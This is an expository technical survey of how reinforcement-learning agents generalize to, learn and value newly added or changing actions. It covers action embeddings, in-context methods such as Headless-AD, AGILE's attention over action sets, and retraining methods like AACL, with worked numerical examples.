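In block stacking, policies performed poorly when whole classes of shapes were held out of training. They trained on domes, rectangles, capsules, triangles, arches and spheres, then had to build with cubes, cones, cylinders and other shapes. Jain and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few classes. Even with familiar classes, policies sometimes started a tower with a tall but unstable shape such as a pyramid.

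### Fewer recordings per action

Collecting a thousand recordings of every new action is hard outside a simulator. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, describes AGLO, a method meant to work with only a few recordings of each action.

An embedding computed from only a few recordings is noisy. If the errors in separate recordings are independent, averaging 16 recordings reduces the typical error to 1/4 of a single recording's, while averaging 1,024 reduces it to 1/32. Noise can make the embeddings of two different tools overlap, so AGLO trains its encoder to produce embeddings that distinguish the actions. Contrastive learning, a common way to do this, moves the embeddings of two recordings closer together if the recordings show the same action and further apart if they show different ones.

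The other change is to train the policy on synthetic action embeddings as well as real ones. This should make it harder for the policy to memorize particular embeddings, and it gives the policy some training on embeddings that lie between those of real tools. But no tool exists for a synthetic embedding, so the policy can't try the action in the environment to see what it does. Any information about the action's value has to come from real actions, which again means assuming that similar embeddings imply similar values.

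AGLO significantly outperformed earlier zero-shot methods on several benchmark tasks. The comparison supports the method where recordings are scarce, but a small set of recordings can miss rare behavior, and no encoder can make up for that. Suppose a tool behaves unusually in 1 percent of its encounters with a ball, for instance when the ball hits its edge. The chance that none of the recordings include this behavior is about 90 percent with ten recordings and 0.003 percent with 1,024.

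*ShadowDancer* (2026) tested recordings of unseen actions with a different kind of network, a video world model, which predicts what a game will look like after each action. After training, the researchers added a new character and a two-handed sword to the game and recorded the character walking, turning and attacking on one map. Frozen encoders processed the recordings in a single pass, and the model reproduced the character's gait and the swing of the sword on another map, although it had not been trained on either motion. This is encouraging for the encoding half of the problem, but a world model does not choose actions, so the test leaves open whether a policy would swing the sword at the right moment.

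### What the recordings leave out

Jain and colleagues assume the recordings already exist, because how to make them depends on the application. In CREATE, a script could launch a ball at each tool 1,024 times and save seven positions per launch. For a real peeler, someone would have to build and run a test rig.

When no recordings exist, a description in words may replace them. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) follows Jain and colleagues in making the policy depend on the available actions, but it starts from text. It sets a new action's weights so that a language model is initially about as likely to choose the action as to write its description. Further training then adjusts the weights. An agent can also learn about an action by trying it during the task, which requires no advance information but uses up some steps.

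The recordings must also show the properties that matter, because a policy gives two actions with identical embeddings the same score in every state, whatever else distinguishes them. In the recommendation task, the chance of a click depends on how well the product's 16 numbers match the user's, plus a constant for each product that is hidden from the agent by design. Under Jain and colleagues' formula, if two products both have a match of 0, one with a constant of 1 gets a click 14 percent of the time and one with a constant of −1 gets a click 7 percent of the time. A policy that had never recommended either product would have no basis for choosing the better one.

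When the researchers added the constant to the embeddings, all the methods did better on both training and unseen products. The hidden constant may also explain why the entropy bonus mattered so much in this task. A policy can identify a training product by its 16 numbers and memorize that users often click on it, but this doesn't help with a new product.

Recordings need to show the property that the policy needs, but they don't have to show the task itself. The recordings of the grid skills, for example, contain no lava, but they show the path each skill takes. The policy learns from other skills which paths are dangerous, and it can apply that to a new one. A short video of a peeler on a carrot, however, would not show that the blade goes blunt after ten carrots.

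Some properties of an action depend on which other actions are available. In Jain's example of hanging a picture, a nail is a good first choice only if there is also a hammer. Recordings of the nail alone don't show this, and the 2020 policy scores each action independently of the others, so the nail gets the same score with or without a hammer unless the state shows the hammer.

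## Learning what new actions do by trying them, without retraining

If nobody has recorded what a peeler does, the robot can still find out by in-context learning, for example by trying the peeler on a carrot. This works only if its training has taught it to use the results of its earlier actions.

### Learning from other agents' histories

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, taught a network this skill by showing it how other agents learn. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved each agent's observations, actions and rewards, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict the next action in these histories. Training minimizes

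−Σ log P(a_t | h_{t−1}, o_t),

where a_t is the action the recorded agent took, o_t is what it observed at that moment and h_{t−1} is its history up to then.

The recorded agents got better with practice, so the transformer can predict their actions accurately only if it also predicts the improvement. In a new task, the program adds the result of each action to the transformer's input. The transformer chooses its next action by predicting what a learning agent with that history would do, so its choices improve with experience.

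In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9-by-9 grid. Training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. The transformer still became nearly optimal on mostly new combinations, as long as its input could hold two to four episodes. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour failed to explore in most of the tasks, probably because an expert that already knows where the goal is doesn't search for it.

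These transformers still had one output per action. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues found that performance fell when the actions swapped outputs or new actions replaced them (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, 2024). Adding shuffled action lists to the training data didn't help, and the network could not handle more actions than it had outputs.

### Headless-AD

Sinii and colleagues removed the output layer, or head, and called the result Headless-AD. It chooses an action as follows:

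1. The program gives each available action a random embedding, which has nothing to do with what the action does.
2. It lists all these embeddings at the start of the network's input. The history comes next, with the same embeddings standing for the actions taken.
3. The network outputs a single vector â of the same length as an embedding.
4. The program multiplies â by each available embedding, and a softmax turns the products into probabilities.

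Suppose the knife has the embedding (1, 0, 0), the spoon (0, 1, 0) and the peeler (0, 0, 1). If the network outputs (2, 1, 0), the robot picks up the knife 67 percent of the time, the spoon 24 percent and the peeler 9 percent. An extra tool needs another embedding but no new weights. In some experiments, the program took the action whose embedding had the largest dot product with the network's output.

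The embeddings are orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero), so the network can raise one action's probability without also favouring another. If the dot product of the knife's and the peeler's embeddings were 0.6, an output of four times the knife's embedding would give the knife a score of 4 and the peeler 2.4 instead of 0. But there can be no more orthogonal embeddings than there are numbers in each one, which limits the size of the action set.

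The program draws new action embeddings at every training step. A vector that stands for "two cells right" in one step may stand for "one cell up" in the next, so memorizing what a vector means is useless. The network can predict the recorded agent's choices only by looking up what happened after the same vector appeared earlier in the history. The training actions are therefore as unfamiliar to the network as any action it is given later.

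### Larger sets of slot-machine arms

Sinii and colleagues first tested Headless-AD on slot-machine arms that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The training histories came from 10,000 problems, each with 4 to 20 arms and 300 pulls. The agent recorded in these histories used Thompson Sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible payout rate for each arm based on the results so far, then pulls the arm with the highest draw.

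The researchers then tested the frozen network on problems with up to 50 arms. In the table, a score of 0 matches random choices and a score of 1 matches Thompson Sampling. The lower rows show versions with one part of the design changed.

| | 20 arms | 30 arms | 40 arms | 50 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Headless-AD | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| No list of available actions | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
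| Random embeddings, not orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Trained to copy the action's embedding exactly | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Headless-AD matched or beat networks trained with ordinary algorithm distillation for each number of arms, and its lead was largest with many arms. In a second set of problems, where the best arm depended on the situation, it performed about as well as the algorithm it was trained to imitate. The networks trained for a specific number of arms failed to learn these problems when there were many arms. Sinii and colleagues suspect that the random embeddings help by making the training data more varied. They also note that ordinary algorithm distillation is sensitive to its training settings, so better settings might narrow the gap.

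An agent can score well on this scale without exploring much. The version in the last row of the table tried only 2.4 arms on average and then stuck with them, yet its score rose to 0.80 with 50 arms. With that many arms, Thompson Sampling has only six pulls per arm and spends many of them on poor arms, so an agent that barely explores doesn't fall far behind.

### New moves in a dark room

The other main test was a grid with an invisible goal, where each action was a sequence of three steps. Each step could be up, down, left, right or staying put, which gives 125 actions. The researchers trained Headless-AD on 50 of them and tested it with new goals on the other 75, on all 125 together and on shuffled lists. Its performance was stable across these sets, with an average success rate of 87 percent. With 75 and 125 actions, it beat networks trained from scratch on those exact sets.

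The 125 sequences have only 25 different end points, so most of the new actions ended in the same place as an old one, as in Jain and colleagues' grid maze. Sinii and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which the training actions moved the agent by zero, one or three cells and the test actions moved it by two. Success dropped slightly but stayed well above the level achieved by choosing actions at random.

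The set of 125 mixes old and new actions, but the old ones also get new random embeddings, so at the start of the test the network can't distinguish them from the new ones and has to learn again what they do. The result shows that the network can learn to use a large mixed set, but not that it would choose a new action over one whose effect it had already learned.

### Before the first trial

Suppose the robot finds a peeler and a letter opener, both untried. Since their embeddings are random, it has no reason to prefer either. It may still favour one, but this preference would change when the embeddings are redrawn.

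There are two possible exceptions. If a grid is known to have exactly one action for each direction, an agent that has tried three of them can infer what the fourth does. An action's place in the list could also be a clue, because a transformer can use the order of its input. In the slot-machine training data, the odd-numbered arms were better 95 percent of the time. But Headless-AD did almost as well as Thompson Sampling when the even-numbered arms were better, so it can't have relied much on the order of the arms.

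Training determines how readily the policy tries new actions and how it responds to the results, but it can't determine which of several new actions the policy will prefer. Suppose a policy copies Thompson Sampling perfectly and knows that one arm pays out 80 percent of the time. If it initially considers all payout rates equally likely for a new arm, it has a 20 percent chance of pulling that arm. The chance falls to 4 percent if the first pull fails and rises to 36 percent if it succeeds. The version of Headless-AD that tried only 2.4 arms learned from the same histories, so the choice of training loss alone can change how much a policy explores. Sinii and colleagues also chose their training settings partly by how many different actions the network tried.

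Real networks only approximate such a rule. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested transformers that learn to predict the best arm from a record of pulls, along with a version that learns to continue such records. Some performed about as well as Thompson Sampling. But when the researchers reordered the same results, the networks' choice probabilities shifted, which should not happen under Thompson Sampling. With 5,000 problems per test, even small shifts are statistically significant, so Thompson Sampling may still roughly predict what a network will choose. But good performance alone doesn't show that a network follows the rule.

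Forecasting is harder still if the peeler arrives after the robot has used the knife for a hundred salads. Sinii and colleagues kept the action set constant within each test, so no action appears late in their histories. A policy trained on agents that explored less over time might ignore the peeler. Run and Ding describe the general problem as deciding which parts of the history still apply after a change. The robot's knowledge of the knife is still correct, but the knife may no longer be the best choice.

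### How far the approach scales

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) used algorithm distillation to train a single model on tasks from several domains. According to *Vintix II* (2026), that model remained limited on unseen tasks. The newer model learns to predict the best action and does substantially better. Both projects are mainly about new tasks rather than new actions.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) come closer to the problem of unfamiliar actions in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*. They generated worlds and randomized the effects of every action in each one, so "action 3" means something different in each world. This has much the same effect as random embeddings. They trained a network on 6 billion steps, froze it and tested it on new worlds, with 0 percent for random behaviour and 100 percent for the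 best possible. In worlds with 16 states, the network reached 95 percent after about 2,000 steps, while Q-learning reached 92 percent after 297,000. With 128 states, the network scored 80 percent and Q-learning 73 percent. On slot-machine problems, the network did worse than Q-learning, scoring 83 percent to Q-learning's 92 percent.

All these worlds had five actions. When a task had fewer, the researchers assigned the spare outputs to existing actions, but there would be no output for a sixth action. The approach has therefore scaled much further in the number of worlds than in the number of actions.

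Training on more worlds helped networks learn from experience in unseen ones. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 128,000 worlds, keeping the total number of histories the same. In unseen worlds, experience reduced the networks' prediction loss by at most 18, 38, 84 and 85 percent, respectively. The networks trained on few worlds probably memorized them and learned only to identify which one they were in. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* mentions a similar explanation for the poor generalization of early models. But training on more worlds also made learning slower. In familiar worlds, the network trained on 100 worlds needed 880 steps to cut its loss by 80 percent, while the one trained on 128,000 needed 5,200. A policy prepared for a new action to do almost anything needs more trials to find out what it does.

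*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests whether a network learns from the link between actions and their results. It uses a frozen model that predicts the next state of a small grid world. As the number of examples in the input rose from 0 to 256, accuracy on unseen combinations of rules rose from 32 to 69 percent. When the researchers shifted the action labels so they no longer matched the results, accuracy was only 40 percent. A planner using these predictions succeeded 7.4 percent of the time, no better than with no examples.

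Large language models can now learn unfamiliar controls in far more complicated settings. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced puzzle games with no instructions or stated goal, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. Each game allows some or all of five keys, an undo command and clicks on a 64-by-64 grid. The best AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one set of runs, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of the levels.

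The results also depended on what the model could remember. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could keep only its own notes and 98.6 percent when the system also preserved its earlier reasoning. Unlike Headless-AD, a language model starts with broad general knowledge, so its success doesn't show that trials alone would have been enough.

### When a trial can do damage

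In most of these tests, a bad first trial does little harm beyond wasting time. The ARC-AGI-3 paper acknowledges that an action can mean death or lost progress, but it measures all such risks by counting actions. Some of the games have an undo command. A high score therefore shows that a model learns from few trials, but doesn't show that it avoids dangerous ones.

Sinii and colleagues warn that Headless-AD might perform harmful actions before learning that they are harmful, and that someone could add a harmful action on purpose. Whether a trial is worth the risk depends partly on how long the agent can use what it learns. Suppose a salad-making robot gets a new tool. There is a 90 percent chance that the tool saves one minute per salad, and a 10 percent chance that trying it causes damage that takes 100 minutes to repair. Over n salads, trying the tool saves an average of 0.9n − 10 minutes,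 so it is worthwhile only if the robot has at least 12 salads to make.

If designers included such accidents in the training tasks, the policy might learn to be more careful with untried tools, but it would be equally careful with all of them. To try the peeler first and leave the blowtorch alone, the robot needs information about the tools, such as a description or a recording, before it picks one up.

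## How a new action changes the value of the old ones

Adding a tool makes a robot's value estimates for its old actions out of date, because an action's value includes the rewards that later actions bring. A new option late in an episode can therefore change the best choice at the start. A robot that keeps its old estimates may never use the tool, even if it estimates the tool's own value perfectly.

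### The key and the door

Suppose an agent starts next to a coin and a key, and the discount factor gamma is 0.9. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Picking up the key gives no reward, but the agent can still take the coin one step later, so picking up the key has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A well-trained policy therefore takes the coin.

The designers now add an action that opens a locked door with the key and gives a reward of 10. Picking up the key is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, but the frozen network still assigns it a value of 0.9, so the agent takes the coin. The network may assign "open the door" its correct value of 10 in the state where the agent holds the key. A designer who tests the policy only in that state would then find nothing wrong, even though the agent never reaches it by following the policy.

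A softmax policy will occasionally pick up the key. If it does so 1 percent of the time and always opens the door afterwards, its average return rises from about 1 to 1.08, while the highest possible return is 9.

The old values can be wrong even in states far from the door. If the agent needs k steps to fetch the key and reach the door, that plan is worth 10 × 0.9^k, which is more than the coin for any k up to 21.

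### How new actions dilute a softmax

As in the strategy game, new actions take probability away from the old ones, even when they are useless. Suppose one action has a score of 3 and three others have a score of 0. A softmax policy chooses the first action 87 percent of the time. If the designers add twenty more actions with a score of 0, that probability falls to 47 percent. If a task requires ten such choices in a row, the chance of getting them all right drops from 25 percent to 0.05 percent.

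This dilution also changes the value of actions taken earlier. Stepping onto a narrow ledge that takes ten correct steps to cross may be worthwhile with a 25 percent chance of success but not with a 0.05 percent chance. A frozen policy would still step onto the ledge in the second case.

An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action avoids the problem. Designers who want to keep some randomness can divide all the scores by 0.6 before applying the softmax, which brings the best action's probability back to 87 percent. But this also cuts the combined probability of the twenty new actions from 46 to 12 percent, making the agent less likely to discover a useful one.

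### Action sets that vary at random

A policy can learn to allow for missing actions if the available actions vary during training. Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues (2018) worked out the theory for this case in *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets*. One of their examples is online advertising, where an ad becomes unavailable when its campaign runs out of money. In their model, the full set of actions is known and finite, and a random subset is available each time the agent enters a state. The probabilities can depend on the state but not on earlier events.

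The textbook model still applies if the state includes the set of available actions, but with 20 actions, each original state could then become about a million. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the agent doesn't need to treat all these states separately. Because the actions available now carry no information about which ones will be available later, an action's value in a given state is the same whatever else is available. An optimal policy therefore needs only one ranked list of actions per original state, and it takes the highest-ranked action available.

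The ranking of actions in one state depends on how often actions will be available in later states. In a two-state example, the agent can stay in the first state or go to the second, and either choice gives a reward of 0.5. From the second state, it can return by "down", which gives no reward, or by "up", which gives a reward of 1 but is available only with probability p. An agent that always goes, and takes "up" whenever it can, earns (0.5 + p)/2 per step on average. An agent that always stays earns 0.5, so going is better only if p is above 0.5. If "up" was never available in training and is then always available, p changes from 0 to 1, which reverses the ranking of staying and going even though "up" is not an option in the first state.

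The same calculation shows how much occasional exposure can help. Suppose that in training the agent can open the door with probability p when it holds the key, and otherwise has to take the coin. The key is then worth

0.9 × (10p + 1 − p),

which is more than 1 once p is above about 1.2 percent. A policy that has learned the correct values with the door available 2 percent of the time will pick up the key, and will continue to do so when the door is always available. If the door was available only 1 percent of the time, the correct choice in training was the coin, and a frozen policy will stick with it.

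Boutilier and colleagues learn the values with Q-learning, changing only the target, which uses the highest value among the actions available in the next state. They prove that a table of values learned this way becomes correct if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof therefore doesn't cover an action that never appeared in training, and the ranked lists don't include such an action either.

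Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) show in *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* that Q-learning that accounts for which actions are available can break down when states share weights. In their example, every reward is 0, so every value should be 0. The estimated value of moving right is *w* in one state and 2*w* in the next, and *w* starts at −5. If moving right is the only action available in the next state, repeated updates from the step between the two states push *w* towards minus infinity. Ordinary Q-learning, which ignores availability, settles at −4, which is also wrong. Chandak and colleagues instead derive policy-gradient methods that account for the available actions, and prove that the gradient shrinks to zero under standard assumptions. They too assume a known, finite list of actions.

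### When the set stays the same for a whole episode

A ranked list of actions is enough only if the actions available now don't help predict which will be available later. A permanent addition violates this condition, because an agent that has the door action at the start will still have it when it holds the key. The agent can take the coin or the key with or without the door action, but it should rank the coin first unless it has that action, in which case it should rank the key first. No single ranking can do both, so the policy needs information about the action set.

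*Sleeping Reinforcement Learning* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) illustrates the value of knowing when an action will be available. An agent can go straight to its goal for a penalty of 2, or travel to a halfway point without penalty. From there, a penalty-free route to the goal is open with probability p at each step, and each step of waiting adds a penalty of 1. When p is 0.4, the lowest expected penalty is 0.96 if the agent knows in advance when the route will be open, and 1.5 if it finds out only at the halfway point. If it never sees whether the route is open, and a controller adds a penalty of 2 for each failed attempt, it does best by going straight to the goal for a penalty of 2.

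How hard it is to learn a good policy also depends on how the set of available actions changes. Drago and colleagues prove that, given enough training, learning is about as efficient as in ordinary reinforcement learning if the agent sees all the episode's sets at the start or if each step's set is drawn independently at random. But if each set depends on earlier ones and the agent sees only the current set, the training needed can grow in proportion to 2^(A/2), where A is the number of actions. This factor is about a million for 40 actions. This is a worst case in which the agent must learn about a huge number of combinations separately.

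When the agent is given the action sets in advance, their method estimates where each action leads and recomputes all the values whenever the set changes, working backwards from the last step. It also starts every untried action at the highest possible value. If the designers extended its tables to include the door action, the method would immediately raise the key's value, and the agent would fetch the key to try the door. A frozen policy network cannot recompute its scores this way. But the method needs a separate entry for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot that sees through a camera.

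### Networks that relate actions to each other

Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2022), in *Know Your Action Set*, built a network called AGILE that takes the available set as part of its input, whereas the 2020 policy by Jain, Szot and Lim scored each action alone. AGILE works in four steps:

1. It joins each available action's embedding to an encoding of the state.
2. A graph attention network compares every action with every other. For each action, it computes a weighted mix of the information about all the actions, with weights that depend on the state and the actions. It does this twice, which gives each action i a new list of numbers, h_i.
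3. It averages these lists over the K available actions to get a summary of the set, m.
4. A small network f computes each action's score from its new list, the state and the summary.

In symbols,

score(a_i) = f(h_i, s, m), where m = (1/K) Σ_j h_j.

Like the 2020 policy, AGILE can handle new actions and action sets of different sizes. But the number of comparisons it makes grows with the square of the number of actions, from 625 for 25 actions to 250,000 for 500.

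Jain and colleagues tested AGILE on four tasks in which the best choice depends on what else is available.

| Task | Offered in each episode | Why the set matters | Unseen actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with two rivers of lava | 7 of 9 skills | Shortcuts require a digging skill | None |
| CREATE tool puzzle | 23 general tools and 2 activators | A cannon works only if it touches fire | 507 general tools |
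| Simulated recommendations | 20 products | Users prefer lists with one main category and varied subcategories | 250 products |
| Recommendations based on real data | 20 items | The reward favours the same kind of list | 28 of 58 items |

In the grid, an agent that steps into lava dies unless it immediately digs the lava away with the skill for that colour. Each digging skill is available in only half the episodes, so an agent that steps into lava without knowing which skills it has risks death. The policy that scored each action separately always took the longer route around the lava. It reached the goal every time but earned less reward than AGILE, which took the shortcuts through the lava when it had the skills for them.

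AGILE also beat separate scoring in the other three tasks, on both training and unseen actions, though its lead was smaller on the real data. Jain and colleagues present these results as learning curves and do not state the size of the gains. The real-data test relied on simulated clicks from a model that was much less accurate on data it hadn't trained on.

On unseen actions, AGILE did 5 to 20 percent better in the recommendation tasks and 30 to 50 percent better in CREATE than networks that received a summary of the action set but otherwise scored each action from its original embedding. In the grid, they did equally well. A rough summary of the available actions therefore seems to be enough in simple tasks, while detailed comparisons between actions help most when many tools each need a particular partner.

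The attention weights fit this explanation. When AGILE chose a spring in CREATE, it gave a large weight to the trampoline, which works only with a spring. A large weight doesn't prove that the trampoline affected the choice, though. A more direct test would be to remove the trampoline and see whether the spring's score falls.

Later networks have used attention between actions for related problems. *SAINT* (2025) applies it to the parts of a single combined action, such as the settings of several controls. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) applies it to teams, where one agent's best action depends on what the others do. After training, its attention weights linked actions of different agents as well as actions available to the same agent. Both methods coordinate choices made at the same time, which is a different problem from adding an action after training.

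The CREATE test is the most informative one for newly added actions. The five activators were the same in training and testing, but all the general tools in the test were new. Fire is useful only if there is something for it to activate, so AGILE had to estimate the value of a familiar action partly from the embeddings of unfamiliar ones. The frozen policy in the coin example would need to do the same to choose the key when the door makes it valuable. However, AGILE was trained with many other tools that needed the same activators. If no training task had linked a key to a door, training would not have taught the network that connection, and the agent would probably still take the coin.

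## Retraining as the action set grows

An agent that keeps learning can learn to choose the key over the coin. Once it has opened the door and received the reward, training raises its outdated estimate of the value of picking up the key. But the agent first has to try the new action, and the updates that follow can damage skills it already had. Methods for growing action sets differ mainly in the initial score they give the new action and in how much of the old network they allow to change.

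### A hidden space of actions

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, extend the standard decision process to cover newly added actions. They assume that every possible action, including those not yet added, has a position in a hidden space. From time to time, a process outside the agent's control draws new actions from this space and adds them to the set. The agent sees only separate labels, such as "tool 57", not the positions. The states, the rewards and the effects of the old actions stay the same.

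If new actions could be completely unlike the old ones, past experience would be of little use. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that effects change smoothly across the space. For two actions at positions e₁ and e₂,

Σ_s′ | P(s′ | s, e₁) − P(s′ | s, e₂) | ≤ ρ × (distance between e₁ and e₂).

If ρ is 0.1 and two peelers are 0.05 apart, their next-state probabilities differ by at most 0.005 in total, so swapping one for the other changes the next state at most 0.25 percent of the time.

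From this they derive a limit on how much an agent loses by having only some of the possible actions. The best policy with the available actions falls short of the best policy with all possible actions by at most

γ ρ ε R_max / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty per step and ε measures the gaps in the available set. The theorem defines ε as the largest distance between an available action and its nearest available neighbour, but the proof needs the largest distance between any *possible* action and the nearest available one. The difference matters. A kitchen with two nearly identical spoons has a tiny ε under the first definition, even if it has no knife.

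The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because a small difference can arise at every step, and each one can affect the rewards at all later steps. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.45 R_max, which is small compared with the range of possible returns, −10 R_max to 10 R_max. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 49.5 R_max, about a quarter of the full range, so it is not very informative. Above a γ of about 0.9975, the limit exceeds the largest possible difference in returns. Chandak and colleagues used a γ of 0.9 in their recommendation experiments and 0.99 in their maze.

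The same formula limits how much any later addition can raise the best possible return. If the kitchen already has tools close to every possible tool, a new peeler can't help much. But opening a locked door has an effect unlike that of any existing action, so ρε is large and the bound allows a big improvement.

Chandak and colleagues also prove that the shortfall shrinks to zero as the process keeps adding actions from all parts of the space. This can take a long time if the space has many dimensions. Halving the gaps between actions takes about 4 times as many actions in two dimensions and about 65,000 times as many in sixteen.

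### Keeping the decisions and refitting the mapping

The bound describes the best possible policy but doesn't show how to find it. To do that, Chandak and colleagues build on their earlier work on learned embeddings. The decision part of the policy outputs an embedding, and the mapping part turns it into action probabilities, using one row of weights per action. When a new action is added, only the mapping part needs a new row.

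Training after each addition has two phases. In the first, the agent takes random actions, and the program uses the resulting state changes to fit the mapping with the inverse-dynamics objective described earlier. Fitting the mapping is supervised learning, so it usually needs far less data than learning a policy. In the second phase, the program freezes the mapping and improves the decision part with a policy gradient.

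Suppose the decision part outputs (2, 1) when there is a carrot on the board. The knife's row is (1, 1) and the spoon's is (1, −1), so their scores are 3 and 1, and the robot picks up the knife 88 percent of the time. In the random trials, a new peeler changes carrots much as the knife does, so the program gives it the row (1.2, 0.8), for a score of 3.2. The robot now chooses the peeler 52 percent of the time, the knife 42 percent and the spoon 6 percent, although it has not yet received any reward for peeling.

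Errors in the mapping add to the earlier bound, which becomes

γ (ρε + δ) R_max / (1 − γ)².

Here δ reflects how much the effects of the action that the mapping recovers can differ from those of the action taken. In the example with γ = 0.9, a δ of only 0.01 triples the limit from 0.45 R_max to 1.35 R_max.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method in a maze with 256 actions and on the tutorial and media-editor recommendation tasks from their earlier work. In each task, they divided the actions at random into five equal groups. The agent started with one group and received another at regular intervals. After each addition, it used 500 random episodes in the maze, or 2,000 in the recommendation tasks, to refit its mapping.

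They compared the method with two simpler ones. An agent that started from scratch after every addition lost what it had learned. An agent that kept its network and got extra outputs preserved its old skills but made poor use of the new actions, and in the maze it failed completely in some runs. The better of two versions of the new method performed almost twice as well as either alternative on all three tasks.

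Part of this lead existed before the first addition, because learning about similar actions together also helps with a fixed set. The random division also made the new actions fairly easy. Each maze action switches eight actuators on or off. If the actuators are equally strong, opposite ones cancel out, so the 256 combinations produce only 81 different movements. About half of the actions in the first addition would then have duplicated the movement of one the agent already had. Chandak and colleagues do not expect the method to work well for unrelated additions, such as tutorials on an entirely new topic.

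### Action sets that also shrink

*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* covers action sets that shrink as well as grow, as when a robot loses or gains a gripper. It also measures forgetting, which is how much an agent's performance with an earlier action set drops after it trains with a different one.

The method, AACL, uses a similar split. An encoder turns each observed state change into a list of 256 numbers, and a decoder turns these lists into action probabilities. The policy learns to output the lists. When the action set grows, the program adds outputs with random weights to the decoder. When it shrinks, the program masks the outputs of the missing actions. The agent then explores at random for 10,000 steps, and the program adjusts the encoder and decoder. Ordinary training takes 3 million or more steps per action set. A penalty discourages changes to decoder weights that mattered for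 earlier action sets.

Random exploration worked better than exploring with the previous policy. When the action set shrank, the average return in the simplest environment was 0.80 with random exploration and 0.67 with the previous policy. The researchers suspect that the previous policy collects biased data.

They tested AACL in three environments. In MiniGrid, the agent crosses an empty room with three, five or seven kinds of movement. In Bigfish, it steers a fish with three, five or nine movements. In Atlantis, it defends a city with two, three or four actions, most of which fire cannons. The table gives the average return over all three action sets at the end of training. "Fine-tuning" means continuing to train one network. The last column is for an agent that always had access to all the action sets.

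| | AACL | Fine-tuning | Best other method | Constant access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, growing | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MiniGrid, shrinking | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Bigfish, growing | 18.3 | 15.1 | 17.7 | 24.8 |
| Bigfish, shrinking | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 24.8 |
| Atlantis, growing | 59,498 | 51,312 | 31,396 | 296,949 |
| Atlantis, shrinking | 32,818 | 2,913 | 19,541 | 296,949 |

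Apart from the agent with constant access, AACL had the highest return in every row, but its lead was small when the set grew, and on Bigfish it was within the margin of error. Plain fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable choice when designers only add actions. However, the other methods' networks had outputs for the largest action set from the start, an advantage that designers often lack. In Atlantis, even AACL reached only a fifth of the return of the agent with constant access.

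The results for shrinking sets are also relevant to additions, because the researchers kept testing the agents on the larger sets. In MiniGrid, after training with seven, then five, then three actions, the fine-tuned agent's performance with all seven dropped by 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three remaining actions, turning left or right and moving forward, are enough to cross the room, so an agent that ignored the four returning actions would have done well. The agent probably chose the returning actions at the wrong moments because their scores had drifted while they were unavailable, much as happens when designers remove a mask. AACL's performance with seven actions did not drop.

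The researchers also tested agents on larger action sets before training them on those sets, which they call zero-shot generalization. After AACL trained with three MiniGrid actions, its performance with five and with seven had already risen by almost 0.9. But this doesn't show that the policy could use the additional actions, since the original three were enough. The researchers also define a case in which new actions replace all the old ones but did not test it.

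### Starting with coarse actions

Designers sometimes add actions on purpose during training, because a small set is easier to explore. *Growing Action Spaces* starts with a few coarse actions and splits them into finer ones. Each finer action has a parent in the coarser set, and its value is

Q_fine(s, a) = Q_coarse(s, parent of a) + Δ(s, a),

where Δ is a learned correction that starts out small. If pushing a cart to the right at full force is worth 0.6, pushing it at half force also starts at about 0.6.

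Every finer set still includes the coarse actions, so the program can also use each step the agent takes with them to train the values for all the finer sets. Those values are already partly trained when the agent switches to a finer set. When the researchers removed this data sharing, performance got worse in all their main tests.

They first tried the method on two standard problems, swinging up a jointed arm and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The agent received 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 if it took more than 500 steps, and received a small penalty for using force. An agent that started with the finest actions almost never found the goal and learned to use less force instead. Agents with only coarse actions found the goal but used more force than necessary. The agent with a growing action set found the goal early, then learned a slower way to reach it that used less force.

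The larger tests were StarCraft battles in which the agent controlled 50 to 95 units. At first, all units had to take the same action. The program then split them by position into two groups and later into four. Agents trained with the growing method won more often than agents trained from the start with one group or four, and their groups learned to surround the enemy and attack together.

In one variant, the researchers left out the parent's value and computed each group's value as the overall value of the state plus a learned correction. This caused the most striking failure of all the changes they tried. They note that poor starting values may not be the only cause, since training separate corrections may also have pulled the shared layers of the network in conflicting directions. Final performance was also slightly worse with eight or more groups, perhaps because there were often fewer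 surviving units than groups.

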